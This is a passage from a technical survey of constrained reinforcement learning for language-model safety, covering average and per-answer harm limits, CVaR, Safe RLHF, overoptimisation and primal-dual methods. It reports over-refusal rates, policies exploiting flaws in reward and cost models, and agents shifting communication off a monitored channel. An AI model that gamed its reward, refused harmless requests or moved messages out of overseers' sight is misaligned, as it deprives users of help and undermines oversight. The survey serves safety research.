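Concentrating harm in one type of task also makes the average depend on the mix of tasks. If urgent tasks rise from 20% to 40% of the total after training, the policy that uses A for all of them causes an average of 0.4 units of harm 1, twice the limit, without any change in its behaviour. Chittepu and colleagues set their multiplier using a small sample of prompts and warn that it may be sensitive to this kind of mismatch.

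Harm can also build up late in an episode if the limit discounts later harm. With a discount factor of 0.99, about 150 units of harm at step 500 count the same toward the limit as one unit at the start. Later rewards shrink by the same factor, so postponing harm brings no advantage, but the limit does little to restrict harm that occurs late for other reasons.

### Limits on every response

Peng and colleagues replace the limit on the average with a requirement that every answer score at most 0. They do this by rectifying the cost, which means replacing every negative score with zero:

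$$\{C(x,y)\}^+ = \max(C(x,y),\, 0)$$

Safe answers then can't offset harmful ones. In the example with two kinds of prompts, the average rectified cost is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, so the policy fails. The average is zero only if no answer has a positive cost.

Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO) sorts each batch of answers into safe and unsafe. Safe answers affect the update only through their helpfulness, while unsafe ones also carry a penalty for harm. The penalty's weight rises with each batch that contains an unsafe answer, up to a set maximum, and never falls.

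Peng and colleagues tested whether compensation occurs in training by starting from a model whose average cost was already below the limit even though nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Further training under the average limit did not make the model safer, but training with rectified costs reduced the number of unsafe answers.

They also compared RePO with Safe RLHF on two language models. The table gives the average cost, the share of answers that the cost model rated safe, the share that GPT-4 rated safe on a largely different set of prompts, and the change in average helpfulness score from the starting model.

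| Model and method | Average cost | Safe (cost model) | Safe (GPT-4) | Change in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, start | 6.24 | 44% | 24% | – |
| Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 91% | 51% | −0.71 |
| Alpaca-7B, RePO | −13.85 | 96% | 72% | +1.01 |
| Llama3.2-3B, start | 7.51 | 42% | 22% | – |
| Llama3.2-3B, Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 77% | 46% | −1.20 |
| Llama3.2-3B, RePO | −12.43 | 91% | 69% | +0.16 |

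In the Llama model trained with Safe RLHF, safe answers compensated for unsafe ones. The average cost was well below the limit of 0, yet 23% of the answers were unsafe. RePO cut this share to 9% without reducing helpfulness, but it missed its target of no unsafe answers. GPT-4 still judged about three in ten of the RePO model's answers unsafe.

"Rectified" can also refer to a much weaker rule. In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) rectify the average cost instead of each answer's cost, so their penalty applies only when the average exceeds the threshold. With a threshold of 0, the policy that scores −1 and +5 would incur no penalty. They argue that enforcing a limit on every sample would make training brittle, because training would depend on the worst violation among all possible answers. Their cost model instead limits compensation by scoring answers from 0 to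 1, so no answer can earn credit by scoring below zero, and the share of answers that score 1 can't exceed the threshold.

Pandit and colleagues also found errors in the cost scores that Safe RLHF uses. Its cost model learns partly from comparisons between pairs of answers, so it has to score one as more harmful even when both are harmless. Five answers to a prompt give ten comparisons but only five labels of safe or unsafe, and the comparisons can outweigh the labels. In one case, a novelist asked how a character could pick a lock, and the cost model rated as unsafe an answer that recommended calling a locksmith. A mistake like this slightly shifts the total under an average limit, but it matters more when the limit applies to every answer, because training then directly penalises a safe answer.

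### Limits on the worst cases

A less strict alternative limits the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average cost of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of cases:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{1-\alpha}^{1} F_C^{-1}(u)\, du$$

Here $F_C^{-1}(u)$ is the cost that a share $u$ of cases do not exceed. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) states its safety constraint in this form. For the policy that scores −1 and +5, the CVaR is 5 for the worst 10% of answers and 2 for the worst 20%. A limit of 0 would rule the policy out for any $\alpha$ below 60%. But CVaR is itself an average, so low costs can still offset high ones within the tail. If nine-tenths of the worst 10% of answers scored −1 and the rest +8, the CVaR at 10% would be −0.1, which is within the limit.

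The same idea can apply to rewards. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes training a language model to maximise the average reward over the worst fraction of its responses instead of over all of them.

In control tasks, the cases are usually whole episodes. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) measured the worst episodes of policies trained by five standard algorithms on three simulated navigation tasks. The limit was 25 units of cost per episode, and each policy ran for 100 episodes. In every combination of algorithm and task, the worst 10% of episodes had an average cost between 4.4 and 18.2 times the limit.

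Only one of the nine combinations kept its average cost within the limit. It used Constrained Policy Optimization, the algorithm that Achiam and colleagues introduced, and had an average cost of 19 and a CVaR of 139. These figures imply that the worst tenth of episodes caused about 73% of the cost. The other eight combinations exceeded the limit even on average, so in most of the results, the average alone is enough to show that the algorithm was unsafe.

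Tetteh and Fleming then tried four stricter kinds of constraint on one of the navigation tasks. One replaced the reward with a penalty once an episode had used up its allowance. Another predicted the distribution of future costs for each action and penalised its upper tail. As the penalties grew, all four drove the return towards zero, but the CVaR stayed above about 130, more than five times the limit. On two tasks where simulated robots had to run under a speed limit, several methods brought the CVaR within its limit while keeping a high return, including the ordinary multiplier method with a lower threshold for the average.

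The kind of constraint therefore seems to matter less than the task. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that a policy can control its tail when it can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding. Such episodes were common in the running tasks, but in navigation the safe episodes earned little reward or were too rare. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and some of the navigation results come from only one or two training runs.

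### Limits with no allowance

If costs can't be negative, an average cost of zero means that no violation ever occurs, in any state or at any moment, so a threshold of zero leaves no harm to move around. *SB-TRPO* (Kanwar, Wagner and Ong, 2026) uses this fact to turn a hard limit into an ordinary CMDP. The hard limit requires the probability of any violation during an episode to be zero, which is difficult to compute, so the paper requires the expected cost to be zero instead.

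Hard limits are difficult to train for. The Lagrange multiplier rises after every violation and never falls, because the cost can't go below a threshold of zero. Other methods switch to reducing cost alone whenever the policy is unsafe. They tend to produce a cautious policy that achieves nothing, since improving it would require some violations. SB-TRPO requires each step to achieve a fixed share, usually 75%, of the largest cost reduction available, and uses the rest of the step to improve reward.

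Kanwar and colleagues compared it with eleven other methods on eight simulated robot tasks. The table shows the share of episodes without a violation on three of the tasks. The average reward, with unsafe episodes counted as zero, is in brackets.

| Method | Point Button | Point Goal | Car Circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 47% (0.9) | 68% (1.6) | 99% (7.5) |
| Constrained Policy Optimization | 76% (−2.4) | 86% (−1.3) | 99% (1.0) |
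| FOCOPS | 15% (1.3) | 34% (2.2) | 96% (8.1) |

On the two harder tasks, Constrained Policy Optimization was the safest of the three methods but did the task badly enough to earn negative reward. FOCOPS earned the most reward but was unsafe in most episodes. SB-TRPO came in between, but still broke its limit in about a third of Point Goal episodes and half of Point Button episodes. A team that needs a hard limit could not rely on any of these policies.

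Some of SB-TRPO's safety also comes from not using critics, the networks that most of the other methods use to predict future reward and cost. When Kanwar and colleagues added critics to it on Point Button, average reward rose from 1.9 to 5.0, but average cost rose from 15 to 36.

### Limits that hold with high confidence

An average measured on a sample may be below the limit by luck. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, address this by setting aside some prompts for a final test. They train a candidate model on the rest, then compute an upper bound on its average cost from $m$ test prompts:

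$$U = \bar{c} + t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}\frac{s}{\sqrt{m}}$$

Here $\bar{c}$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the test costs, and $t$ is a quantile of Student's t distribution. If $U$ is at or below the limit, the procedure returns the model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the engineer can keep the old model. The probability of returning a model that breaks the limit is at most $\delta$ if the sample mean is roughly normal and users send the same mix of prompts as in the test.

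This protects against sampling error but not against compensation. The policy that scores −1 and +5 answers every risky prompt harmfully, and its scores have a standard deviation of 1.8. With $\delta$ at 0.1 and 4,000 test prompts in the expected proportions, $U$ is −0.36, so the policy passes. With only 25 test prompts, $U$ would be about 0.07 and the policy would fail, so more data makes this policy easier to certify.

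The training stage offers some protection against very uneven costs, because it requires the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation to stay within the limit. Any multiple above 0.22 would exclude the policy in the example.

In 30 trials with 1,000 training samples each and $\delta$ at 0.1, the procedure never returned an unsafe model. This is consistent with the guarantee, but a true failure rate of up to about 9.5% would still produce no failures in 30 trials at least 5% of the time. Chittepu and colleagues also compared the method with Safe RLHF at five thresholds, training each method once per threshold. Both methods met the three loosest thresholds, but only theirs met the two tightest. The test used a modest share of the data in this experiment, which had 72,000 training samples and set aside 4,000 for the test. On 100 prompts, GPT-4 judged their method's answers more helpful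 than Safe RLHF's in 55% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

### Limits on the whole distribution

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares all of a policy's costs with those of the reference policy. The aim is first-order stochastic dominance, which here means that when both sets of costs are sorted, the new policy's cost is no higher at any rank. Suppose the reference policy has a cost of 0 on 90% of prompts and +3 on the rest. A new policy with a cost of −1 on 90% of prompts and +5 on the rest has a lower average, −0.4 compared with 0.3, but it fails the comparison because its highest 10% of costs are +5 rather than +3.

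Training needs a condition that can change gradually, so their method, called RAD, uses a substitute:

$$\int_0^1 w(q)\left(Q_{\text{ref}}(q) - Q_\pi(q)\right)_+ dq \;\ge\; \kappa$$

$Q(q)$ is the cost at position $q$ in the ranking, $w$ is a weight that the designer chooses, and $\kappa$ is the required improvement. The plus sign means that only improvements count. The policy in the example improves by 1 point on 90% of the ranking, so equal weights give a total of 0.9. It passes for any $\kappa$ up to 0.9, although its worst answers have become more harmful. Putting all the weight on the worst tenth, which corresponds to CVaR, gives a total of 0, so the policy fails. Chittepu and colleagues state that the guarantee holds only if the deteriorations vanish, and that this typically happens as training converges.

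They tested seven choices of weights on a small language model. According to the cost model, Safe RLHF gave safe answers to 93% of prompts. RAD with CVaR weights reached 97%, but with equal weights it reached only 92%, so most of the benefit seems to come from emphasising the tail. The CVaR version had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF and was less helpful according to the reward model. Some other versions that emphasised the tail were about as helpful as Safe RLHF.

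The advantage was smaller on HarmBench, a separate set of prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. Another language model judged the CVaR version less harmful than Safe RLHF in 29% of comparisons and more harmful in 25%, with ties in the rest. The CVaR version's win rate varied by about 8 percentage points across three training runs, so the 4-point difference could easily be chance.

### Groups and their intersections

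Sorting the costs by size discards which prompts they came from. If a policy stops harming one group of users and starts harming another equally often and equally badly, the average cost, the CVaR and the sorted list of costs all stay the same. Protecting a group requires a separate limit for that group, and the policy can still move harm among that group's members.

Research on fair classification describes the same problem. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns and colleagues (2018) imagine a population divided equally by race and by gender, and a classifier that accepts all the men of one race, all the women of the other, and no one else. It accepts half of each race and half of each gender, so it looks fair on either attribute alone, even though it rejects everyone in two of the four combinations of race and gender.

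A cap on harm has the same weakness. Suppose a designer limits harmful answers to 5% for each age group and each language, with two equal groups of each kind. A policy could give harmful answers to 10% of young speakers of the first language, 10% of old speakers of the second, and no one else. Every group would be exactly at its limit. With five two-way divisions, the policy could confine harm to two of the 32 combinations, give those users harmful answers 80% of the time, and still meet all ten limits.

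Setting a limit for every combination would prevent this, but each combination would need enough data to check its limit. A test of 4,000 prompts spread evenly over 32 combinations has only 125 prompts for each, so a measured rate of 5% would have a standard error of about 2 percentage points. Kearns and colleagues instead train the classifier against an auditor, a second algorithm that searches a large family of groups for the worst violation. They prove that this search is computationally hard in the worst case, though fast approximate methods worked in their experiments.

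## Several reward models and limits in language-model training

A simulator can count collisions automatically, but a person has to read a language model's answer to judge whether it is harmful. Training takes far more answers than people can read, so models that predict human ratings supply both the reward and the harm scores. A limit therefore restricts predicted harm, and a policy can meet it by exploiting the prediction model's mistakes. The policy can exploit the reward model in the same way, so training can raise the reward while the text gets worse.

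### Safe RLHF

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) presented what they believe was the first method to combine constrained reinforcement learning with human feedback. They started from Alpaca-7B, a small language model that gave harmful answers to about half of their test prompts. *BeaverTails* (2023) had already introduced the labelling scheme they used and tried the same kind of adjustable multiplier.

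In conventional training, people compare two answers and choose the better one overall. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, one answer may be complete and well organised, while another refuses and explains the legal risks. Anyone choosing between them has to weigh helpfulness against harm, and people weigh them differently. Dai and colleagues had crowdworkers judge the two qualities separately. The workers first marked each answer as safe or unsafe, with "safe" meaning no risk in any of 14 categories, such as hate speech or financial crime. They then ranked the answers to each prompt twice, once by helpfulness and once by harmlessness. They agreed with one another 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% for a single overall choice.

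The reward model learns from the helpfulness comparisons. It gives each answer a score $R$, and it predicts that people will prefer answer $y$ to answer $y'$ with probability

$$\sigma\left(R(y) - R(y')\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

A gap of 1 between the scores means a 73% chance of preferring the higher-scoring answer. The cost model learns from the harm comparisons in the same way, but also uses the safety labels. For a pair in which people ranked $y_w$ as more harmful than $y_l$, training minimises

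$$-\log \sigma\left(C(y_w) - C(y_l)\right) - \log \sigma\left(s_w C(y_w)\right) - \log \sigma\left(s_l C(y_l)\right)$$

where $s$ is +1 for an answer labelled harmful and −1 for one labelled safe. The last two terms push harmful answers above zero and safe ones below it. Without them, adding 5 to every cost would leave all the comparisons unchanged, so a threshold of 0 would have no meaning.

The policy then trains to maximise the average reward while keeping the average cost within a threshold $d$, although an average can conceal harmful answers. The multiplier follows the rule

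$$\ln \lambda \leftarrow \ln \lambda + \alpha \lambda \left(\bar{C} - d\right)$$

where $\bar{C}$ is a moving average of recent costs and $\alpha$ is a step size. Working with the logarithm keeps the multiplier positive, but makes it slow to respond when it is small. With $\alpha$ at 0.04 and the average cost 2 points over the threshold, a multiplier of 1 rises by about 8% in one update, while a multiplier of 0.1 rises by only 0.8%. If a policy has been safe for so long that its multiplier is close to zero, a new violation may therefore go almost unpunished for many updates.

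Each policy update weights the reward by $1/(1+\lambda)$ and the cost by $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, where $\lambda$ is the multiplier. A multiplier of 1 weights them equally, and a multiplier of 9 leaves 10% of the weight on reward. Because the weights always sum to 1, the updates don't grow as the multiplier rises.

Dai and colleagues ran the process three times. In each round they sampled answers from the current model, collected new labels, trained new reward and cost models, and trained the policy. From the second round on, they also searched for prompts that still provoked harmful answers and added them to the training data. The threshold was 0 in the first round and −3 in the other two.

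Crowdworkers judged 53% of the original model's answers harmful, and 2.45% of the final model's. People also compared the models' answers, and Dai and colleagues converted the results into Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. The final model gained 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, it would win about 89% of comparisons with the original model on helpfulness and 80% on harmlessness.

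The human judgements are much stronger evidence than a low average cost, because the cost model made many mistakes. In the third round, it correctly classified 86% of test answers as safe or unsafe, down from 96% in the first, presumably because the later prompts were harder. A single cost also covers all 14 categories of harm, so the method can't prevent one category from getting worse while the others improve. If the test prompts were spread evenly over the categories, a third of the answers in one category could be harmful even with an overall rate of 2.45%.

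Dai and colleagues also trained policies with seven fixed penalty weights from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less, or 5 or more, improved one quality but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 improved both, but by less than Safe RLHF did, according to GPT-4. They tried no weights between 2 and 5, so a finer search might have come closer to Safe RLHF's results.

The adjustable multiplier accounted for only part of the improvement. When Dai and colleagues replaced the cost model with the raw scores of a safety classifier, harmlessness improved much less. Training on single overall preferences made the model more helpful, as Safe RLHF did, but improved harmlessness much less.

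Many later methods keep this setup and change one part of it. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) uses the same multiplier rule for models that handle images as well as text. Pandit and colleagues replace the adjustable multiplier with a fixed penalty weight. Chittepu and colleagues leave the language model unchanged and trade off reward against cost while it generates an answer. Their earlier work on high-confidence constraints added the final safety test because Safe RLHF offers no formal guarantee that the trained model meets its limit.

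### When a higher score means worse text

A limit can also stop a policy from earning too high a score. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, studied rewards that combine several imperfect scores. Raising one of these scores improves the text at first, but makes it worse beyond a level they call the proxy point.

They trained GPT-2, a small language model, on DailyDialog, a collection of everyday conversations. The model read part of a conversation and wrote the next remark. One score, METEOR, measured how closely the wording matched the remark in the data, allowing for synonyms. The other measured intent, using a classifier that sorted remarks into types such as questions and statements of information. The model earned 1 if its remark matched the type of the original and 0 otherwise.

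Moskovitz and colleagues measured quality independently by averaging three measures of overlap with the original remark and three of length and variety. They chose this evaluation score partly because it rose and then fell as either training score increased, and they state that it isn't meant to represent human preferences. The experiment therefore shows how to deal with overoptimisation where it exists, but not how common it is.

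To find the proxy points, they first trained the model on one score at a time. They then combined the data from all these runs and fitted a surface that predicted the evaluation score from the two training scores. The surface was highest at an intent score of 0.48 and a METEOR score of 0.23, which differed from the proxy points they had found separately.

The difference arises because training on one score also changes the other. Suppose text is best when both scores are 4, and gets worse with the sum of their squared distances from 4. Both scores start at zero, and training on either one raises the other half as fast. Training on the first score alone improves the text until that score reaches 4.8, because the second score has only reached 2.4 and is still rising towards 4. The same holds for the second score, so separate tests would give a proxy point of 4.8 for each. Raising both to 4.8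 would overshoot the best text. If training on one score lowered the other, the separate proxy points could be too low instead.

### Minimum, maximum and exact limits

Moskovitz and colleagues compared five ways of using the two scores, all based on proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. They plotted the full results as curves and also printed evaluation scores for answers to three randomly chosen prompts. The last column gives the averages of those scores.

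| Method | Main objective | Limit on each score | Evaluation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Raise a weighted sum of the scores | None | 0.63 |
| PPO-SAT | Reduce the squared distance from the proxy points | None | 0.61 |
| All-PPO | Raise a weighted sum of the scores | At most the proxy point | 0.63 |
| μ-PPO | Stay close to the reference policy | At least the proxy point | 0.66 |
| ξ-PPO | Stay close to the reference policy | Exactly the proxy point | 0.68 |

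Three answers per method are weak evidence, but μ-PPO and ξ-PPO also did better than the other methods in the full results, which average five training runs per method. ξ-PPO was slightly better at the end of training.

A minimum limit lets a score drift past its proxy point. Suppose the intent score has reached its proxy point of 0.48, but METEOR is still at 0.20. The multiplier on intent falls towards zero, so the policy is no longer rewarded for raising intent. The multiplier on METEOR stays positive, and if the changes that raise METEOR also raise intent, intent will go past 0.48. Only the objective of staying close to the reference policy counteracts this. In the experiment, μ-PPO's intent score kept rising past its proxy point. Moskovitz and colleagues suggest this may explain why μ-PPO finished slightly behind ξ-PPO.

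An exact limit prevents this drift by allowing the multiplier to become negative. When the intent score is above 0.48, a negative multiplier makes any further increase reduce the reward, which pushes the score back down. Multipliers on harm caps never go below zero, but a negative one is useful here because the text gets worse when the score is either too low or too high.

A maximum limit also prevents overshooting, and All-PPO did stay below both proxy points. But its objective pushes up the same scores that the limits hold down. Its multipliers and scores swung more widely than those of the other constrained methods, and Moskovitz and colleagues think these swings made its results worse. The METEOR multiplier in ξ-PPO also oscillated, but with long stable periods.

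When Moskovitz and colleagues lowered both ξ-PPO thresholds by 10%, the text improved faster at first but levelled off at a lower quality. Raising both by 10% led the policy to overoptimise the scores, and the text got worse. Proxy points chosen jointly also gave better results than those chosen separately.

To make the comparison with fixed weights fair, they allowed ten runs for tuning the weights, the same number they used to find the proxy points. They then trained PPO and ξ-PPO for three times as long as the tuning runs. ξ-PPO performed better over this longer training, although one of its three runs became unstable after about twice the usual time. This supports the idea that good fixed weights depend more on the length of training than good thresholds do.

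Searching for thresholds during training can reduce the number of runs. One version adjusted the thresholds using periodic measurements of the evaluation score, so it needed only one run of double length. When a third training score was added, this method outperformed PPO while using one-third as many training steps in total. However, the added score, BLEU, is also one of the six measures in the evaluation score, so the policy appears to have been evaluated partly on a score it was trained on.

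The sample answers show that the evaluation score is rough. In one conversation, someone says they were rejected by New York University, and the original reply is sympathetic. ξ-PPO's reply, "What did you do?", scored 0.65. PPO-SAT's reply asked whether something had happened, which seems at least as suitable, but it scored 0.62.

### Mixture of Judges

In *The Perfect Blend*, Xu, Helenowski and colleagues (2024) argue that no single combination of rewards can suit every prompt. A reward that is 90% helpfulness and 10% harmlessness may work for ordinary questions but produce risky answers to dangerous ones. Their method, developed at Meta, sorts training prompts into five tasks and gives each task its own reward model and set of checks, called judges.

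| Task | Reward model | What the judges check |
|---|---|---|
| General chat | Helpfulness | Style, needless refusals, factual errors |
| Following instructions | Helpfulness | Exact requirements, such as the number of paragraphs |
| Mathematics and code | Helpfulness | Correct final answers, code that passes its tests |
| Engagement | Engagement | Style, needless refusals |
| Harmful requests | Safety | Safety violations |

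Some judges are simple programs, such as one that checks over 30 kinds of instruction and another that runs the code the model writes. Others are language models, such as one that compares factual claims with verified information. Each judge gives a yes or no, and an answer has to pass every check for its task.

The method uses no multipliers. Xu and colleagues tried three ways of training on the judges' decisions. The first, CRPG, gives each answer the reward

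$$\tilde{R}(x,y) = \begin{cases} \sigma\left(r(x,y) - r(x,\bar{y})\right) & \text{if } y \text{ passes every check} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $\bar{y}$ is a baseline answer to the same prompt. The upper line is roughly the probability that people would prefer the new answer to the baseline. If the new answer passes and scores the same as the baseline, it earns 0.5. If it fails any check, it earns 0, however much the reward model likes it. The second method, CODPO, teaches the policy to prefer the highest-scoring answer that passes over the lowest-scoring one that fails. The third, CRRAFT, discards the answers that fail and trains on the best of the rest.

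Training without multipliers leaves less to tune and avoids the oscillation they can cause. But engineers can't see from the training run how much each check reduces reward, as they could with multipliers. If they add a check and helpfulness falls, they have to retrain without it to find out whether the check caused the drop.

Xu and colleagues compared these methods with PPO and with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons between answers without a separate reward model. All the methods started from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that had been briefly trained with DPO. The chat column gives the win rate against a GPT-4 model, and the code column gives the share of HumanEval programming problems solved without examples in the prompt. The last two columns give the rates of safety violations and needless refusals.

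| Method | Chat | Code | Violations | Needless refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 13% | 15% | 3% | 16% |
| DPO | 16% | 59% | 2% | 17% |
| PPO | 25% | 0.6% | 3% | 12% |
| CRPG | 26% | 76% | 5% | 4% |
| CRRAFT | 43% | 70% | 2% | 12% |
| CODPO | 18% | 57% | 1% | 24% |

PPO's score on code fell to almost zero, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the policy exploiting flaws in the reward model. But the same policy solved 66% of the problems when the prompt included four examples. This suggests that it could still program but had stopped giving answers in a form the test accepted.

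The judges seem to have prevented this collapse. When Xu and colleagues removed them from CRPG, its score on code also dropped sharply after about 180 of the 600 training steps. But the judges had access to correct answers and program tests, which the reward models didn't use, so part of the benefit may come from this extra information rather than from treating the checks as constraints. PPO also used one combined reward model for all tasks, so it differed from CRPG in more than one way.

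Two of the three methods reduced either violations or needless refusals but increased the other. CRPG cut needless refusals from 16% to 4%, but violations rose from 3% to 5%. CODPO cut violations to 1%, but needless refusals rose to 24%. CRRAFT reduced both. The three methods used the same judges, so the training algorithm must also have affected the balance. Xu and colleagues don't give error margins for these rates, and some of the differences in violations are only one or two percentage points.

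Separating the tasks also doesn't remove every conflict between them. Each training step updates one shared set of parameters using a weighted sum of the gradients from all five tasks, with weights chosen in advance. Training the model to refuse less in ordinary conversation could therefore make it refuse less when a request is dangerous. No judge checks for safety in the general chat task or for needless refusals in the harmful-request task, so each task's limits cover only one side of this trade-off.

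### Finding several multipliers at once

More recent work has returned to adjustable multipliers and tried to make them more reliable. Researchers call these methods primal-dual because they adjust both the policy (the primal variable) and the multipliers (the dual variables). In *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, Li, Ju and Shroff (2026) describe a general problem in which a policy maximises a weighted sum of some scores while keeping any number of others above a minimum. They also sort existing methods into three families.

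One family of methods, which includes Safe RLHF, alternates between small changes to the policy and small changes to the multipliers. A second trains the policy almost to completion for each new set of multipliers, which reduces interference between the two sets of updates but takes much more computing. A third finds the multipliers first and trains the policy only once. This is possible because the best policy for any given multipliers has a known formula when there is a penalty for departing from the reference policy.

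The example with options A, B and C shows how the third approach works. Suppose the reference policy picks each option a third of the time, the penalty weight $\beta$ is 2, and both harms have a cap of 0.2. The best policy picks A, B and C in proportion to

$$e^{(10-\lambda_1)/2}, \qquad e^{(8-\lambda_2)/2}, \qquad e^{4/2}$$

Under both caps, the policy should use A and B for 20% of tasks each and C for 60%, so the first two quantities must each be a third of the last. This gives $\lambda_1 = 8.2$ and $\lambda_2 = 6.2$ without any training. These are higher than the earlier values of 6 and 4 because the penalty for departure now also favours keeping A and B. For a language model, an engineer would estimate the corresponding averages from sampled answers. But Li and colleagues point out that a neural network may be unable to reproduce the ideal policy, in which case these multipliers may not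 be right for it.

The first family has a different weakness. As in the control problems, its guarantees generally cover the average over a whole training run, while developers normally release the last version. Li and colleagues illustrate the difference with a type of problem in which one variable tries to raise a product and another tries to lower it. In the simplest case, the product is $xy$, the solution is $x = y = 0$, and the usual updates are

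$$x \leftarrow x + \alpha y, \qquad y \leftarrow y - \alpha x$$

Each update multiplies the distance from the solution by $\sqrt{1 + \alpha^2}$, where $\alpha$ is the step size, so the variables spiral outwards. With a step size of 0.1, they are about 145 times as far from the solution after 1,000 updates as they started.

Li and colleagues correct this with an optimistic method, which predicts where the next step will lead before taking it. At each step, it provisionally updates the policy using the previous multipliers, and the multipliers using the previous policy. It then goes back and makes the actual updates using the provisional values. Applied to the product $xy$ with the same step size, this kind of correction shrinks the distance to less than 1% of its original value over 1,000 updates.

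The last policy and multipliers provably approach the best solution if training can choose any possible policy. For a neural network, the proof guarantees only that the last version gets close to that solution, and how close depends on estimation errors and on what the network can represent. The proof also assumes that some policy meets every limit with room to spare, so it doesn't apply when no policy can meet all the limits. The recommended step size is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of limits, so four times as many limits would halve it.

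Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, reduce the number of models that a developer has to train. Safe RLHF needs a reward model, a cost model and the final language model. Du and colleagues train two language models instead. They first use DPO to train one on the helpfulness comparisons, and the probabilities it gives to two answers then reveal the difference in their rewards. For a policy $\pi$ that is optimal at multiplier $\lambda$, the difference in cost between answers $y$ and $y'$ is

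$$\Delta c = \frac{1}{\lambda}\left(\Delta r - \beta\, \Delta \log \frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right)$$

where each $\Delta$ means the value for $y$ minus the value for $y'$. Training adjusts the second language model until the right-hand side correctly predicts which answers people judged more harmful. The method then updates the multiplier and repeats.

Du and colleagues prove bounds on how far the resulting policy falls short of the best reward and how far it exceeds its limit. They report that, on a dataset from the Safe RLHF project and on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite false answers, their method balances helpfulness and harmlessness better than most earlier methods and about as well as the best of them.

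The formulation has only one cost. With a second, the equation would contain two unknown differences, so comparisons about one harm could not train the policy without some estimate of the other. A developer might then have to train a separate cost model, which would remove much of the saving. The equation also divides by the multiplier, so it can't be used when a limit doesn't bind and its multiplier is zero.

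Tests with several adjustable multipliers are less advanced than the theory. Moskovitz and colleagues used two and three scores, but with GPT-2 on short everyday conversations. Safe RLHF used a larger model and human judgements, but only one constraint. Mixture of Judges applied several checks to a much larger model, but without multipliers.

### Practice at large developers

Published research only partly shows how large developers train the models they release. Dai and colleagues cite reports from OpenAI and Anthropic as evidence that both companies trained models on prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. They also cite Meta's Llama 2 as an example of a method that requires developers to adjust the weights between rewards and costs by hand. In its work on Mixture of Judges, Meta tested constraints on a 70-billion-parameter model, but the experiments used mostly public data and don't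 establish how Meta trains its products.

Recent research still uses fixed weights. *JudgePanel* (2026) trains a language model to evaluate other models' answers and combines several rewards using GDPO. GDPO samples a group of answers to each prompt, rescales each reward within the group, and then adds the rescaled rewards with fixed weights. The rescaling prevents a reward with a large numerical range from overwhelming the others.

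Rescaling differs from a threshold, though, because it penalises each unsafe answer more as unsafe answers become rarer. Suppose a safety reward is 1 for a safe answer and 0 for an unsafe one. Each unsafe answer gets a rescaled score of −1 if four of eight answers are unsafe, but −2.6 if only one is. An adjustable multiplier would instead fall once the average cost was below its threshold.

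## Evidence on what changes when one fault is suppressed

When a capped harm falls, the policy may have stopped causing it, or may now cause it where nobody is measuring. Liu and Xia (2026), in *Monitoring One Channel Is Not Communication Control*, make this point about artificial agents that message each other. Less traffic on a monitored channel can mean that the agents communicate less, that they have moved to another channel, or that only the measurement has changed. A test for displacement therefore has to measure more than the capped harm.

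### What a test needs

The clearest evidence comes from comparing training runs that differ only in the constraint. Liu and Xia train five copies of each system identically for 2,000 updates, then give four different treatments and leave the fifth unmonitored. Comparing one model before and after training gives weaker evidence, because training changes a model in many ways even without a constraint. For example, if answers get shorter after safety training, the cause could be the constraint or the style of the training examples.

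A test also has to measure quantities the constraint doesn't cover, preferably ones chosen in advance. With twenty of them and the usual 5% significance threshold, about one will appear to change by chance even if the constraint affects none.

Testing several thresholds also matters, because a cap on one harm can increase another harm at one threshold and reduce it at a stricter one. This happens in a variant of the example with options A, B and C.

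Finally, an intervention has displaced harm only if the targeted harm falls. If that harm stays the same and other harms get worse, the intervention has just damaged the policy.

### Refusing harmless requests

A language model trained to decline harmful requests may also start declining harmless ones, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer process. XSTest, a standard test for this, contains 250 harmless prompts that sound sensitive and 200 similar prompts that are unsafe. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) reports that a model trained to give a fixed refusal declined 76% of the unsafe prompts and 9.2% of the harmless ones. The 9.2% figure doesn't show what safety training changed, since the model may have declined some harmless prompts before it.

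*Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) compares a model before and after safety training, using 1,000 prompts that look toxic but are harmless. The original model refused 53% of them, and the training raised this by 13 percentage points. Both rates are probably much higher than in everyday use, because the prompts were chosen from a type that widely used models tend to refuse. The test also used only one wording of each prompt. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) points out that most such tests can't detect a model that answers a question but refuses a paraphrase of it.

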